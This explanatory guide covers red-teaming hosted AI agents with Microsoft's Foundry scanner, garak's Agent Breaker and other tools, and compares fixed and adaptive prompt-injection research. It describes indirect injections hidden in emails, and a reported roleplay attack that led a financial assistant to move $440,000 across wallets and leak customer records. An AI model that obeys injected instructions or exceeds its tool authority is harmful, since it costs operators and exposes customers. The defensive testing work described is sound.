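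The tester then creates what Microsoft calls a red team, which is a container for runs that share the same tests, and chooses the evaluators that will score the results. Next, the scanner drafts a list of prohibited actions, or taxonomy, based on the agent and the descriptions of its tools. Microsoft divides these actions into three groups:

| Group | Microsoft's examples | When the agent may do it |
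|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Facial recognition, social scoring | Never |
| High-risk | Financial transactions, medical decisions | After a person confirms |
| Irreversible | File deletions, system resets | After the agent discloses the action and a person confirms |

A person must approve the list before the run and can edit it. This is the most important step for the refund agent. Because a refund is a financial transaction, the draft might require human confirmation for every refund, but the shop's rule lets the agent refund up to $100 for damaged goods without asking anyone. If the approver leaves the draft unchanged, the scanner could count a permitted $40 refund as a successful attack.

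The approver also has to notice any rules missing from the draft, such as a ban on looking up a stranger's order. The scanner uses the approved list both to write its attacks and to judge the results. If a rule is missing, the prohibited-actions test doesn't try to make the agent break it or report a violation, so the agent looks safer than it is. Microsoft calls its own list illustrative, though it discourages customers from removing the default prohibitions that come from regulation.

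The tester then picks the strategies and the number of turns. Microsoft's sample uses reversed text, Base64 and indirect injection, with five turns. The scan runs on Microsoft's servers, and the sample code checks every five seconds whether it has ended, then downloads the individual results to a file. The code also stops waiting if the run fails or someone cancels it, so the tester should check the final status before taking a short list of successful attacks as a sign that the agent is secure.

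### How each test builds its cases and decides success

For the prohibited-actions test, the scanner writes hostile prompts from the approved list and the descriptions of the agent's supported tools. An evaluator then checks the agent's replies and the output of its tool calls for violations, so it can catch a refund that the reply conceals. But the test depends on the shop's tool descriptions. If the shop describes its refund tool only as "handles payments", the scanner may have too little information to write a good attack on the $100 limit.

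To test for sensitive data leakage, Microsoft fills simulated Azure services, such as a database or a password store, with invented financial, medical and personal records. The scanner then tries to get the agent to reveal them through direct requests, such as asking for a bank account number, or disguised ones, such as asking the agent to generate sample account numbers for compliance purposes.

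The scanner checks for leaked data by looking for text formatted like sensitive data. Microsoft says it counts a match whether the data is real or the model made it up. If an agent answers the compliance request with an invented account number, the attack counts as a success even though the agent revealed nothing about anyone. The scanner can also miss a real leak. If the refund agent tells one customer that another customer bought a lamp in March, it has leaked private information, but the sentence contains no number or code for a pattern to match. Testers should therefore read the replies as well as the score.

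The task adherence test checks whether the agent achieves the user's goal, obeys its rules and follows the right procedure. It includes both ordinary and hostile requests, and the evaluator marks each result pass or fail. The rules can cover the format of the answer, so a shop's agent might fail for laying out a reply incorrectly or for paying a refund without checking the order. The overall rate doesn't separate these failures, although only the second costs the shop money.

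This test complements the one for prohibited actions. An agent that refuses every refund would do very well on the test for prohibited refunds, but it would fail task adherence as soon as a customer with a broken lamp asked for a legitimate refund. A developer who tightens the agent's instructions after a bad scan should run both tests again to see whether the agent has become safer or has just stopped doing its job.

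Indirect prompt injection is an attack strategy, so it must be used with one of the agent tests, which defines success. Microsoft has a dataset of harmless user requests, each paired with an invented email or document that contains a placeholder. The scanner replaces the placeholder with an attack for the risk being tested and delivers the text through a mock tool. The attack succeeds if the agent follows the hidden instruction, for instance by performing a prohibited action or leaking personal data.

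### An indirect injection against the refund agent

Suppose the refund agent can search the shop's customer emails, and the shop has built both the search and refund tools on Azure services that the scanner supports. The approver has listed refunds above the purchase price as a prohibited action.

The scanner starts with a harmless request, in which a shop employee asks the agent to summarise the latest email about a broken lamp. It pairs the request with an invented email and replaces a placeholder in that email with an instruction to refund $900. It then sends the agent only the employee's request. The agent calls its mock search tool, which returns the invented email, and the model then chooses its next step.

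The attack fails if the agent only summarises the email and succeeds if it calls the refund tool for $900. The result is harder to classify if the agent stops and asks the employee to approve a $900 refund. Under a policy that allows such refunds with human confirmation, the agent has broken no rule. But the email has still changed what the agent does, and a busy employee might approve the request without reading it closely.

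The shop can also use the result to locate the weakness. If the agent resists nearly all direct attacks but often follows instructions in emails, the shop should look first at how it checks tool results.

Microsoft's mock tools can only retrieve invented data and can't imitate an action. For example, they can't mark an order as refunded and then reject a second refund for it. They therefore can't simulate an attack that depends on how a payment system responds.

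Microsoft also says that it lacks a completely locked-down sandbox, so it limits its attacks to avoid real-world harm. Real attackers don't limit themselves this way, which is one reason a low attack success rate may understate the risk. A refund call could reach whatever payment system the shop has connected to the agent, so the shop should connect one that can't move real money.

### What the scanner can't test

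The assumption that the scanner supports both of the shop's tools was a generous one. These were the supported types in December 2025:

| | Supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Prompt agents and container agents on Foundry | Foundry workflow agents, agents outside Foundry |
| Tools | Azure tools | Function tools, non-Azure tools, browser automation, computer use, connected agents |

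With a function tool, the model requests a call and the developer's code carries it out. A shop with its own payment system could well build its refund tool this way, and the scanner then wouldn't support the tool that matters most. Because the scanner also excludes connected agents, to which an agent can hand part of its work, it can't test attacks that pass from one agent to another. The May 2026 version of Microsoft's cloud guide still listed only prompt and container agents as possible targets. The guide doesn't list supported tools, so testers should check the current list before they plan a scan.

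Microsoft says the tests for prohibited actions and data leakage work only in English. The leakage test also doesn't cover leaks from memory or the model's training data.

Microsoft's material is less clear about how many turns an attack can have. It describes the tests for prohibited actions and data leakage as single-turn, but its sample code, which builds a run from the list of prohibited actions, sets the number of turns to five. The launch post of November 2025 already contained this setting, so a later change to the scanner doesn't explain the difference. The setting may matter only with a multi-turn strategy such as Crescendo, and the sample doesn't use one. A tester can find out by running a small scan and counting the messages in the results. Until then, a low score shouldn't count as evidence that the agent can resist a customer who builds a false story over several messages.

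Microsoft warns that the invented data doesn't represent the data agents handle in real use. An agent might detect a hostile instruction in a short, tidy email but miss it in a thread of forty messages. The runs also simulate attackers rather than a normal mix of customers, so an attack success rate of 6% doesn't mean that 6% of the shop's conversations will go wrong.

Neither of Microsoft's launch posts gives an attack success rate for any agent. The November post quotes an executive at Blue Yonder, a supply-chain software company, who says the scanner helps the company find risks before they become costly, without giving figures. Developers can still compare an agent's results with its own earlier ones. In Microsoft's workshop exercise *Create a red team agent and baseline*, they run a first scan to establish a starting point.

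Such comparisons need many attacks. Suppose 12 of 200 attacks succeed in the first scan and 7 of 200 succeed after the shop rewrites the agent's instructions. The rate has fallen from 6% to 3.5%, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Microsoft also warns that the models that score the results can be inconsistent between runs and produce false positives. The shop should repeat both scans before concluding that the new instructions helped.

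Microsoft intends the scanner to find known risks at scale and recommends that human experts analyse what it finds. People are also more likely to discover new kinds of failure. Microsoft (2026) added seven to its list of failure types after its human red team spent a year attacking deployed agents.

### Redacted attacks and temporary runs

In cloud runs, Microsoft redacts the attack prompts from the scan results so that developers and other staff don't have to read harmful material. This makes sense for prompts about violence or self-harm, but it also makes failures harder to fix. If the refund agent pays out $900 and the developer can't read the message that caused it, the developer can't easily resend it to test a repair. One remedy is to write a new attack with the same objective and strategy, and check that it works on the old version of the agent before trying it on the repaired one.

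When the agent-specific tests target an agent on Foundry, Microsoft makes the run transient, so the Agent Service doesn't log the harmful data or store the agent's replies. This keeps attack text out of the organization's ordinary records, where someone might later mistake it for a real incident. Testers therefore shouldn't count on finding the conversation in those records, and should save the scanner's results as soon as the run ends.

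Microsoft recommends running these tests in a "purple environment", a non-production system with resources like those in production. For the refund agent, this could be a copy with the same model, instructions, guardrails and permissions, connected to invented orders and a payment system in test mode. A copy with fewer permissions would be safer to attack, but it might block actions that the live agent would carry out.

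Microsoft also recommends scheduled scans after an agent goes into service. The shop can follow both pieces of advice by running the scheduled scans on the copy and updating it whenever the live agent changes.

### What Amazon and Google offer instead

As of early December 2026, neither Amazon nor Google appears to have its own direct equivalent, a product that sends prompt injections to a customer's hosted agent and scores what the agent does. Amazon comes closer than Google, but its documentation is inconsistent about how close.

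In *AGENTSEC07-BP05 Regular security assessments and red teaming*, AWS advises companies that run agents to scan them automatically, on a schedule and whenever they deploy a new version, and to have people carry out attacks at regular intervals. It suggests building a library of attack scenarios that covers tool misuse, false memories, failures of coordination between agents, and ways around human approval. For each scenario, the company should write down what counts as success and which of its defences ought to detect the attack. A tester who sends the refund agent a hostile delivery note can then learn whether the agent paid and whether anyone at the shop received an alert.

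AWS also suggests using AgentCore Evaluations, its service for grading agents, to measure an agent's quality before and after an exercise. For automated attacks, it recommends AWS Security Agent, which it says covers prompt injection, jailbreaking and goal hijacking (redirecting an agent to an attacker's purpose).

AWS made Security Agent's penetration testing generally available on 31 March (AWS, 2026). The customer supplies web addresses, login details and, optionally, source code. Security Agent then explores the application, tries to break in and reports the weaknesses it confirmed. It also works on applications that run on Azure, Google Cloud or a company's own servers. AWS has since made it part of a larger security service called AWS Continuum.

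However, AWS's documentation describes Security Agent as a tool for testing web applications. As of August 2026, AWS listed 13 types of risk that customers could include in a test, including SQL injection (slipping commands into a database query) and malicious file uploads, but not prompt injection. AWS says that the tool can also follow leads to novel findings, so it might discover a prompt injection, but a shop has no good reason to rely on that. According to the same documentation, Security Agent can't run scheduled tests or connect to automated deployment systems, so it can't provide the scans that AWS recommends for every new version.

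The more detailed product documentation is the better guide to what Security Agent tests. A shop could check whether it tests for prompt injection by running it on a test agent made obviously vulnerable to that attack. Before a test, AWS requires customers to prove they control the target address, using a domain record or a page on the site. Amazon owns the address of an AgentCore agent, so the shop would probably have to test the agent through the shop's own website.

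Security Agent could still find weaknesses that matter to the refund agent. One of its 13 risk types covers applications that fetch a record using an identifier supplied by the user, without checking whether that user may see it. If the shop's order page has this flaw, a customer can read a stranger's order by changing the order number, even if the refund agent would have refused to look it up.

Amazon's newer products mostly find and restrict agents. According to Infobae's *Amazon amplía su alianza con OpenAI y anuncia nuevas herramientas de seguridad* (2026), AWS presented two previews at its December conference. Continuum for agents lists a company's AI agents and separates approved ones from those that staff run without permission. Greenlight turns rules written in everyday language into limits on an agent and checks each action in a separate environment. Greenlight might block a $900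 refund, but the shop would still need an attack tool to find out whether its rules had gaps.

Google's nearest product is Agent Simulation. Google Cloud's *Simulate agent behavior* describes how a language model writes test cases from the agent's instructions and tool definitions. Each case has an opening message and a hidden plan, which gives the simulated user a goal and instructions for responding to the agent's questions. A model then plays the user for up to five turns by default, and Google records the agent's replies and tool calls in a trace.

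The tester can guide the test cases with a written instruction. Google gives the example of users who try to book a flight and then change their minds. A tester at the shop could ask for customers who falsely claim to be managers and press for larger refunds, which would make the simulation a simple test of direct prompt injection. But Google doesn't describe any attack strategies for the simulated user, which can only send messages. To test indirect injection, the shop would have to plant the hostile delivery note in its test data and write its own check for an improper refund.

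Several other Google products sound similar but do different things. *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Agent Anomaly Detection, which monitors the traces of deployed agents for tool misuse but does not attack the agents. It was in private preview in September. A tester could use it alongside an attack tool to see whether it detects a successful attack.

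Google also owns the security company Wiz, whose Red Agent probes a customer's systems. In ITPro's *The goal for this year will be to automate all security processes* (2026), Wiz's co-founder Yinon Costica says it finds security exposures and programming interfaces that are open to the internet. It might find that the refund agent's address lacks a login check, but finding such a flaw is different from persuading the agent to misuse a tool. Google's CodeMender can simulate attacks in a sandbox, according to Help Net Security's *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats* (2026), but it looks for vulnerabilities in program code.

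Organizations that host agents on Amazon or Google can still use some of Microsoft's tools. Brady reports that Foundry has been able to grade traces from agents on other clouds since May 2026. This feature scores an agent's behavior but doesn't attack the agent, so the hostile messages have to come from another tool.

Microsoft also released an open-source framework, RAMPART, in May. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Open-Sources RAMPART and Clarity to Secure AI Agents During Development* (2026) explains that it builds on PyRIT. Microsoft designed PyRIT mainly for security researchers who attack a finished system from outside, and RAMPART for engineers who write tests while they build one. An engineer at the shop could turn the $900 email into a test and run it after every change to the agent. RAMPART needs only an adapter, which works like a connector, so it could in principle test an agent on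 AgentCore or Google's Agent Runtime if the shop writes one.

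## Agent Breaker, an open-source probe that attacks an agent's tools

If a shop hosts its refund agent on Amazon or Google, or if Microsoft's scanner doesn't support its refund tool, it can attack the agent with garak instead. garak (Generative AI Red-teaming & Assessment Kit) is a free, open-source scanner from NVIDIA. Its Agent Breaker probe uses a language model to study the agent's tools and write attacks on each of them.

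### From fixed prompts to an attacking model

Derczynski and colleagues (2024) compare the scanner garak to Nmap, which discovers computers on a network by sending them packets and analysing the responses. Similarly, garak sends prompts and analyses the replies. In garak, a connector is called a "generator", a scorer is called a "detector", and a "buff" rewrites prompts, for example by encoding or translating them.

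Version 0.18.0 of garak has more than 190 probes, according to its project page. Some send prompts that a person wrote in advance, including a plea for a Windows 10 product key. A fixed list gives every agent the same test, so a developer can compare results between agents or versions. But the list's author had never seen the refund agent and didn't know about its $100 limit. Agent Breaker's attacking model can read a description of the refund tool and ask for nine refunds of $100 each, a request that a general list would include only by luck.

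According to AppSec Santa, a directory of security tools, Agent Breaker was added in garak version 0.15.0. A default garak run can send 80,000 requests or more, but it doesn't include Agent Breaker. The tester has to specify the probe by its full name, agent_breaker.AgentBreaker. If the tester gives only the module name, agent_breaker, garak selects only the probes in that module that are on by default, which leaves Agent Breaker out.

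### The attack loop

garak's documentation describes a loop that amounts to seven steps:

1. **Load the agent's description.** The probe reads the agent's purpose and a list of its tools from a configuration file. If the file lists no tools, the probe asks the agent what tools it has, and the attacking model converts the answer into the same format.
2. **Analyse each tool.** The attacking model works out what the tool does and how it works.
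3. **Look for weaknesses.** The model identifies ways to exploit that particular function.
4. **Write an attack.** The model turns a suspected weakness into a message for the agent.
5. **Send the message in a new conversation.** The agent should see none of the earlier attempts.
6. **Judge the reply.** A judge model decides whether the attack worked and how confident it is. If it finds at least partial success with a confidence of 0.7 or more, the attack stops.
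7. **Revise.** Otherwise, the attacking model reads all the earlier attempts and replies, writes an improved attack and returns to step 5. By default, each tool gets up to five attempts.

The documentation doesn't specify whether a success ends the whole run or only the attack on that tool. The limit is per tool and the final score covers all tools, so the probe probably moves on to the next tool.

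Suppose the attacking model's first message to the refund agent claims to be from a manager and asks for $900 back on a lamp. The agent refuses, replying that it can't refund more than $100. The attacking model uses that limit in its second message, which asks for several refunds of less than $100 each. The agent replies that it has already refunded that order once. The third message might spread the refunds over several orders. A person testing the agent by hand would work in much the same way.

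Promptfoo has a similar loop, described in its guide *Iterative Jailbreaks Strategy*. The loop starts from a base prompt and refines it over four rounds by default, whereas Agent Breaker starts from an analysis of the tool.

The default attacking model is gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI that garak calls through NVIDIA's NIM service. The model receives the tool descriptions and the agent's replies, so a shop should use invented customer records or run the attacking model itself.

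### How many attacks each tool receives

With five attempts per tool, an agent with 8 tools can face up to 40 attack conversations, and an agent with 12 tools up to 60. Agent Breaker also has a cap, max_calls_per_conv, which is 50 by default. According to garak's documentation of its basic probe types, reaching this cap is one reason an iterative probe stops.

It is unclear what the 50 calls cover. The setting's name suggests a single conversation, but Agent Breaker opens a new conversation for every attempt, so that cap would never take effect. A cap of 50 for each tool would also have no effect, because each tool gets only five attempts. The remaining possibility is that all the tools share the 50 calls, and a careful tester would plan for that.

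If they do share the cap, the agent with 8 tools gets its full test, but the agent with 12 tools could fall 10 attempts short. How much this matters depends on the order of the attacks. If the probe finishes with one tool before starting the next, 10 tools get five attempts each and the last two, which could include the refund tool, get none. If it attacks every tool once before starting another round, all 12 get at least four attempts and 10 miss the fifth, which is a much smaller loss.

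A shared cap would also be more likely to leave tools untested in agents that appear secure than in weak ones. If 3 of the 12 tools fail on the first attempt and the other 9 resist every attack, the probe needs 3 + 9 × 5 = 48 attempts and stays under the cap. It needs all 60 only if every tool resists the first four attempts.

The tester can avoid the problem by setting the cap well above the number of tools times the number of attempts per tool. For 12 tools, a cap of 70 leaves room for the questions the probe sends when it has no tool list. garak logs every attempt in a report file, so the tester can also check afterwards that the run reached every tool.

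Five attempts may be too few. Palo Alto Networks' *Beyond Jailbreaks* describes a test in which a roleplay attack on a financial agent worked only on the fifth attempt.

garak's configuration guide gives a default of five "generations", which means that garak sends each prompt five times. At that setting, the 40 attempts become 200 requests to the agent, and the 60 become 300. These totals exclude the attacking model's own calls for analysis, writing and judging.

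Iterative probes can also branch. If one prompt produces several different replies, the probe may write a separate follow-up to each, and the number of attempts can grow exponentially. A second limit, by default 256 times the number of opening prompts, eventually stops this growth. Agent Breaker's documentation doesn't mention whether the probe branches, so a tester should start with one tool and count the requests.

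Setting generations to 1 makes the budget easy to predict. But garak's maintainers recommend at least 2 in their guide to faster runs, because a single try can miss behaviour that appears only sometimes.

### Connecting the probe to a hosted agent

garak has a connector for Amazon Bedrock, but it is the wrong one for this job. According to garak's documentation, it calls foundation models through Bedrock's Converse interface. A tester who selects it and enters the name of the refund agent's model will test that model without the shop's instructions or tools. If the configuration file still describes the refund tool, the attacking model will write attacks on a tool that the target doesn't have.

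The general web connector can reach an agent if the tester supplies an address, a request template and the location of the answer in the reply. garak's documentation lists template placeholders for the attack and an access key, but none for a new session ID. Agents Classic requires a session ID in the request's address, so a fixed address would put all 40 attacks in one session. The agent's earlier refusals would then remain in its context, and step 5 of the loop would fail without an error message. The Responses protocol on Foundry avoids this because it leaves out earlier messages unless the connector requests them.

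Authentication can also be an obstacle. A template can hold an Entra or OAuth token, but the token may expire during a long run. Amazon's signed requests need a new signature for each message, and the connector's documentation doesn't describe a way to generate one.

For most hosted agents, it is easier to have garak call a Python function that the tester writes. The function receives the attack as a string and must return a string. It can use the cloud provider's software library to sign the request, open a new session and join the pieces of a streamed reply.

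Timeouts can cause an agent to repeat an action. Garak's web connector waits 20 seconds by default, then sends the request again. An agent that looks up an order, checks a policy and issues a refund could easily take longer, so the first request may still be running when garak sends the second. The shop could then issue two refunds for what garak records as one attack. A longer timeout makes this less likely, and testing with a mock refund tool avoids issuing real refunds.

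The connector retries after error code 429 by default. AgentCore returns code 402 when a quota is exceeded, so a tester using AgentCore should add 402 to the retry list. garak can also skip requests that return certain codes. On Foundry, a tester shouldn't put code 400 on the skip list, because a guardrail block can return 400, and garak would then leave out attacks that the guardrail stopped.

### Tools the agent invents or leaves out

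Asking the agent to list its tools is convenient, and an outsider with access to the chat could do the same, but the answer isn't reliable. The developer may have told the agent to keep its tools secret. The agent may also answer in general terms, such as "I can help with orders and payments", so the attacking model has to guess which tools exist.

Suppose an agent with 8 tools lists 6 of them correctly, omits the other 2 and invents 2 more. The probe still plans 40 attempts, the same number as for a correct list, but 10 of them go to tools that don't exist and the 2 omitted tools get none. Attacks on the invented tools may even appear to succeed if the agent goes along with a request to use one and reports that it did.

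A tester with access to the cloud account should copy the tool list from the agent's configuration into garak's file. Running discovery once and comparing the two lists is still worthwhile, because an outsider could most easily target the tools that the agent reveals.

The configuration file holds only the agent's purpose and each tool's name and description. It has no separate place for rules, so the tester should write the important ones, such as the $100 limit, into the purpose or the tool's description. Agent Breaker's documentation also doesn't mention a step for a person to approve a list of prohibited actions, like the one in Microsoft's scanner. The attacking model determines what counts as a weakness, and it may include something the shop allows.

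### Replies that describe actions

garak treats every target as a system that takes in text and returns text. According to garak's documentation of the scorer, the judge receives the agent's reply, the name of the tool under attack, the suspected weakness and the attack message. It doesn't receive the platform's trace, so it may count a refund that the agent only claimed to make, and miss a forbidden lookup that the agent made before declining.

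The judge may also lack the shop's rules. Unless the description of the weakness includes the $100 limit, the judge can't distinguish a forbidden refund from a permitted one, such as $40 for a broken lamp.

A false success does more harm in Agent Breaker than in a fixed list of attacks, because Agent Breaker stops attacking a tool after the first success. If the agent says it has issued a refund but hasn't, the probe can stop testing the refund tool before it finds an attack that works. The shop's developers then get a report of a weakness they can't reproduce, and the real weakness remains undiscovered.

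Dolan-Gavitt (2025) warned in a talk at the Black Hat security conference, *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, that simply asking a language model whether a vulnerability is real produces very high rates of false positives. Real vulnerabilities are rare, so even a fairly accurate judge can produce more false alarms than true findings. Dolan-Gavitt proposed having the attacking model supply evidence that ordinary code can check. For instance, the tester plants a hard-to-guess string where the attacker shouldn't be able to reach it, and the attack counts only if it retrieves that string.

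At the shop, the tester could plant such a string in a stranger's order record. If the string turns up in a reply, the agent has read and disclosed that record. Refunds change data rather than reveal it, so the tester can instead check each reported success against the mock refund tool's log.

A custom Python connector is another remedy. On Agents Classic, which can return the trace with the reply, the connector's function could add a list of the actual tool calls to the text it returns. Both the judge and the attacking model would then receive this list, so the attacking model would revise its attack with more information than a customer would have. The tester should therefore keep these results separate from results based on the reply alone.

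By default, Agent Breaker uses the same model as attacker and judge. The documentation for GOAT, another garak probe, recommends different models for the attacker, the target and the judge, because sharing one may cause missed successes. Agent Breaker's scorer has its own model setting, but it reuses any verdicts the probe stored during the attack, so changing only that setting may leave the verdicts unchanged.

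The final score also needs careful reading, because garak pools replies over all attempts and tools and prints the number of acceptable replies out of the total. Suppose an attacker breaks all 8 of an agent's tools, with one reply per attempt. If each tool breaks on the first attempt, 0 of 8 replies are acceptable and the attack success rate is 100%. If each breaks only on the fifth, 32 of 40 replies are acceptable and the rate is 20%.

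More attempts can even make the same agent look safer. Suppose 2 of the 8 tools fail on the first attempt and the other 6 never fail. With five attempts per tool, the success rate is 2 out of 32, or 6.3%. With ten, it is 2 out of 62, or 3.2%. The tester should use the report file to count how many tools failed and on which attempt.

### Stored memory and leftover changes

A new conversation starts with an empty message history, but it doesn't necessarily clear the agent's memory. If the refund agent stores facts about each user and every attack comes from the same test account, facts stored during the first attack may still be in memory during the second. This can happen when the connector reuses a memory ID on Agents Classic, or when Google's Memory Bank creates memories during the run.

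The agent may become more suspicious if it remembers that this customer keeps impersonating managers, but if the second attack leaves it with a memory that the customer *is* a manager, that memory may make the fourth attack succeed. That would be a serious weakness, yet garak's record would show only that the fourth message worked. A developer who sent the same message to a clean copy of the agent would see it fail and might dismiss the finding.

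The simplest precaution is to turn memory off or give each attempt a new user, and to test memory separately. The shop's database also needs resetting between attempts. If the second attack gets a refund for an order and the judge misses it, the agent may refuse the third attack only because the order now shows as refunded.

### Attacks outside the probe's reach

Agent Breaker sends each attack as the first message of a new conversation, so it can't build up a false story over several messages, even though the attacking model learns from earlier attempts. According to *Attack strategies*, in the documentation for the open-source agent framework Strands Agents, multi-turn attacks have more opportunity to manipulate an agent that keeps state or uses tools.

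GOAT does hold a single conversation, with up to five turns by default, but its standard goals concern harmful text and its scorer checks for jailbreaks. A tester can give it a custom goal, such as obtaining an excessive refund, but would also need a way to check that the refund took place.

Agent Breaker also chooses its targets one tool at a time, which makes it less suited to attacks that need several tools. The refund agent might have separate tools that look up orders, save notes and email customers. An attacker could have the agent save a stranger's address in a note and, in a later request, email that note to someone else. Each call could look acceptable by itself. The attacking model might produce such a chain, but the loop doesn't search for one.

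Agent Breaker cannot test indirect injection because it delivers every attack as a user's message and never writes in the delivery note that the agent reads during a lookup. garak has separate probes for injections hidden in other text, but its connectors send those probes' prompts directly to the agent. A tester could write a Python connector that places each prompt in a test order's delivery note and then asks the agent to summarise the order. This would work better with the separate probes than with Agent Breaker, whose attacks read like requests from a customer.

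Some of the problems that NVIDIA's red team finds don't appear in an agent's conversations. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* lists four failures that recurred in the team's assessments over six months: missing access controls, tools that let an attacker run arbitrary code, unrestricted outgoing network connections, and passwords or keys stored as plain text. Agent Breaker might find the second failure by attacking a tool that runs code. It could report an open network connection only if one of its attacks happened to use it and the agent said so in its reply. Someone with access to the cloud account can check the network settings directly.

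## A generic attack list compared with attacks tailored to the agent

Writing attacks for one agent's tools, as Agent Breaker does, takes more work than sending every agent the same list. A test that Palo Alto Networks published in March 2026 suggests that tailored attacks are more effective. The company scanned one financial assistant with a standard attack list and again with attacks based on a profile of the assistant. The assistant's risk score was 11 out of 100 with the standard list and 71 with the tailored attacks.

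### The assistant and the two scans

Palo Alto Networks built the assistant for internal research. Users chat with it to check balances, review past transactions and get investment advice. Its four tools verify a user's login details, check a balance, withdraw funds and run SQL database queries. The SQL tool is the most dangerous because the assistant accepts users' queries word for word, and SQL commands can change records as well as read them.

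The generic list consisted of known attacks that a tester could send to any chatbot. None of its attempts to get past the assistant's content-safety rules succeeded. Other attacks did much better. Attempts to extract the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, worked every time. Attempts to make the assistant disclose its tools worked 51.9% of the time, and prompt injections about 20%. The product still rated the overall risk as low. (The score is not a probability, so 11 doesn't mean an 11% chance of a successful attack.)

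The tailored scan began with a profiler, a program that questions the target to find out what it can do. Through conversation alone, the profiler found the names of the four tools, the layout of the database and which tools required a login. It also found that the content filter blocked exactly three keywords, that there was no limit on the rate of requests, and that the average wallet held $13,622.87. A second program used this profile to write attacks that produced unauthorised database queries, fraudulent withdrawals and leaks of other customers' data.

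### Changed wallets and leaked records

The most expensive attack was written as a film scene. The message included a fake authorisation for "aggressive portfolio rebalancing" and told the assistant to use its SQL and withdrawal tools and ignore any errors from the balance check. On the fifth attempt, the assistant searched the database for accounts with more than $10,000 and ran an update on each. It reported moving $440,000 across 88 wallets.

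The company also published logs, which it says prove that the assistant changed wallet balances and made transactions beyond its authority. The logs are much better evidence than the reply, although the company attributes the $440,000 total to the assistant's report.

The attack also shows why knowing the assistant's tools might help, since a balance check in the withdrawal tool offers little protection if the assistant can change the same balances through SQL. Palo Alto Networks recommends enforcing authorisation in the tools. For this assistant, that could mean a database account limited to reading the logged-in customer's rows.

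The other main attack used a message framed as part of a forensic accounting investigation. The assistant returned wallet IDs, balances and complete transaction histories for users 12, 45 and 78. The evidence for this attack is weaker, because the company shows the assistant's reply but mentions no logs. The leak is still plausible, given what the SQL tool could read.

### Why the scores might differ

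The company attributes the gap to "system awareness and persistent adaptive attempts". The test can't show how much each contributed, because the tailored scan had a profile of the tools and also kept revising its attacks and trying again. The film attack worked only because of those revised attempts.

To separate the two, the company would have needed four scans, of which it reported only two:

| | Without a profile of the agent | With a profile |
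|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks | 11 (generic list) | Not reported |
| Adaptive, repeated attacks | Not reported | 71 (tailored scan) |

The scans also had different goals. By the company's own account, the generic list mainly tested content safety, while the tailored attacks were meant to steal money and data. A fixed list written for financial agents in general could include a request to withdraw money from a stranger's account, and might have found some of the same weaknesses without any profiling.

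The test covered one poorly defended agent. Profiling might have helped much less against an agent with strict permissions. Palo Alto Networks doesn't say how many attacks each scan sent or whether the agent ran on a managed platform, so the result may not apply to agents hosted on Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The company also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells the profiler and the attacking program together as part of its Prisma AIRS product.

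### Independent tests of fixed and adaptive attacks

Other researchers have found large gaps between fixed and adaptive attacks on agents that use tools. One of the clearest results comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), working with the UK AI Security Institute. In January 2025, CAISI's *Technical Blog* described tests of an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests used AgentDojo, an open-source benchmark in which agents handle simulated email, banking, travel and Slack tasks while reading content that contains hidden instructions.

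The red team developed new attacks using a random sample of the office tasks, then tested them on others it had held back. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time. This supports the claim that a fixed list of attacks can make an agent look far safer than it is.

The result gives less support to the idea that an attacker must study the agent's tools. The red team had tailored its attacks to the model using office tasks, but the attacks also worked in the banking, travel and Slack environments. CAISI concludes that real attackers may succeed without detailed information about the environment they target.

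CAISI also repeated attacks 25 times each, without rewriting them, for five malicious tasks such as running a harmful script or emailing out a login code. This raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every attack had a 57% chance of working on each try, nearly all of them would have succeeded at least once in 25 tries. Some attacks must therefore have failed almost every time, and an attacker would need a different message for those tasks.

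Newer models show a similar gap. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on the same 1,024 tasks, using each as an agent that reads web pages on a user's behalf. Most of the starting injections came from real websites. When an injection failed, a program rewrote it based on what the agent had done, for up to 64 attempts in total. The original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the model. After rewriting, success rates ranged from 30.66% (Claude Sonnet 5) to 95.41% (Kimi K2).

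Part of this increase could come from having 64 chances instead of one. Attacks also succeeded less often when the attacker wanted the agent to change something rather than give a false answer. The success rate was 81.43% for false answers and 28.52% for changes with GPT-5.5, and 40.57% and 7.90% with Sonnet 5. Changing 88 wallet balances is the harder kind of attack, so the highest overall rates are weak evidence of how often such an attack would work.

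The attacking program in that study received detailed feedback on each failure, which an outsider would rarely get. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) limited its attacker's feedback to how often an injection had worked, allowed six rounds of improvement, and didn't reveal which defence the agent used. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, a filter called PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but let 28.0% of the adaptive ones succeed.

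Ma and colleagues found that rewording attacks had little effect on CaMeL and ROPE, two defences that track where information came from and restrict what the agent may do with it. An instruction disguised as ordinary data still comes from an untrusted source. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but on four of the five models it also did the most harm to the agent's ordinary work.

Adaptive attacks sometimes do worse than fixed ones. In *AutoDojo*, this sometimes happened against weak defences, partly because the attacker had to produce something different from the injections it started with. *ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) studied a milder attack, in which a tool's seller rewrites its name and description so that agents choose it over four similar tools. Ten rounds of rewriting raised the tool's share of requests from about 20% to 81.6% on DeepSeek. But on five of the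 six models, adding a fixed boast to the end of the description worked better than the adaptive rewriting. On Grok 3 Mini, the boast got the tool 89.5% of requests, compared with 50.7% for the adaptive attack. Testers who add adaptive attacks should therefore keep the fixed list too.

### How much knowledge of the target adds

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) comes closer to separating the effect of knowledge from that of adaptation. The attacking program revised its injections in both of the study's test conditions. In one, it knew the exact task the user would give the agent and the data the agent would find. In the other, it had to write a general injection using a set of sample tasks.

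Knowing the exact task made almost no difference to the average success rate. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the specific attacks succeeded 44.6% of the time and the general ones 45.2%. On GPT-5, the rates were 4.5% and 4.7%. But over four independent runs, the general attacks succeeded at least once on 30% of GPT-5's test cases, about twice the share for the specific attacks.

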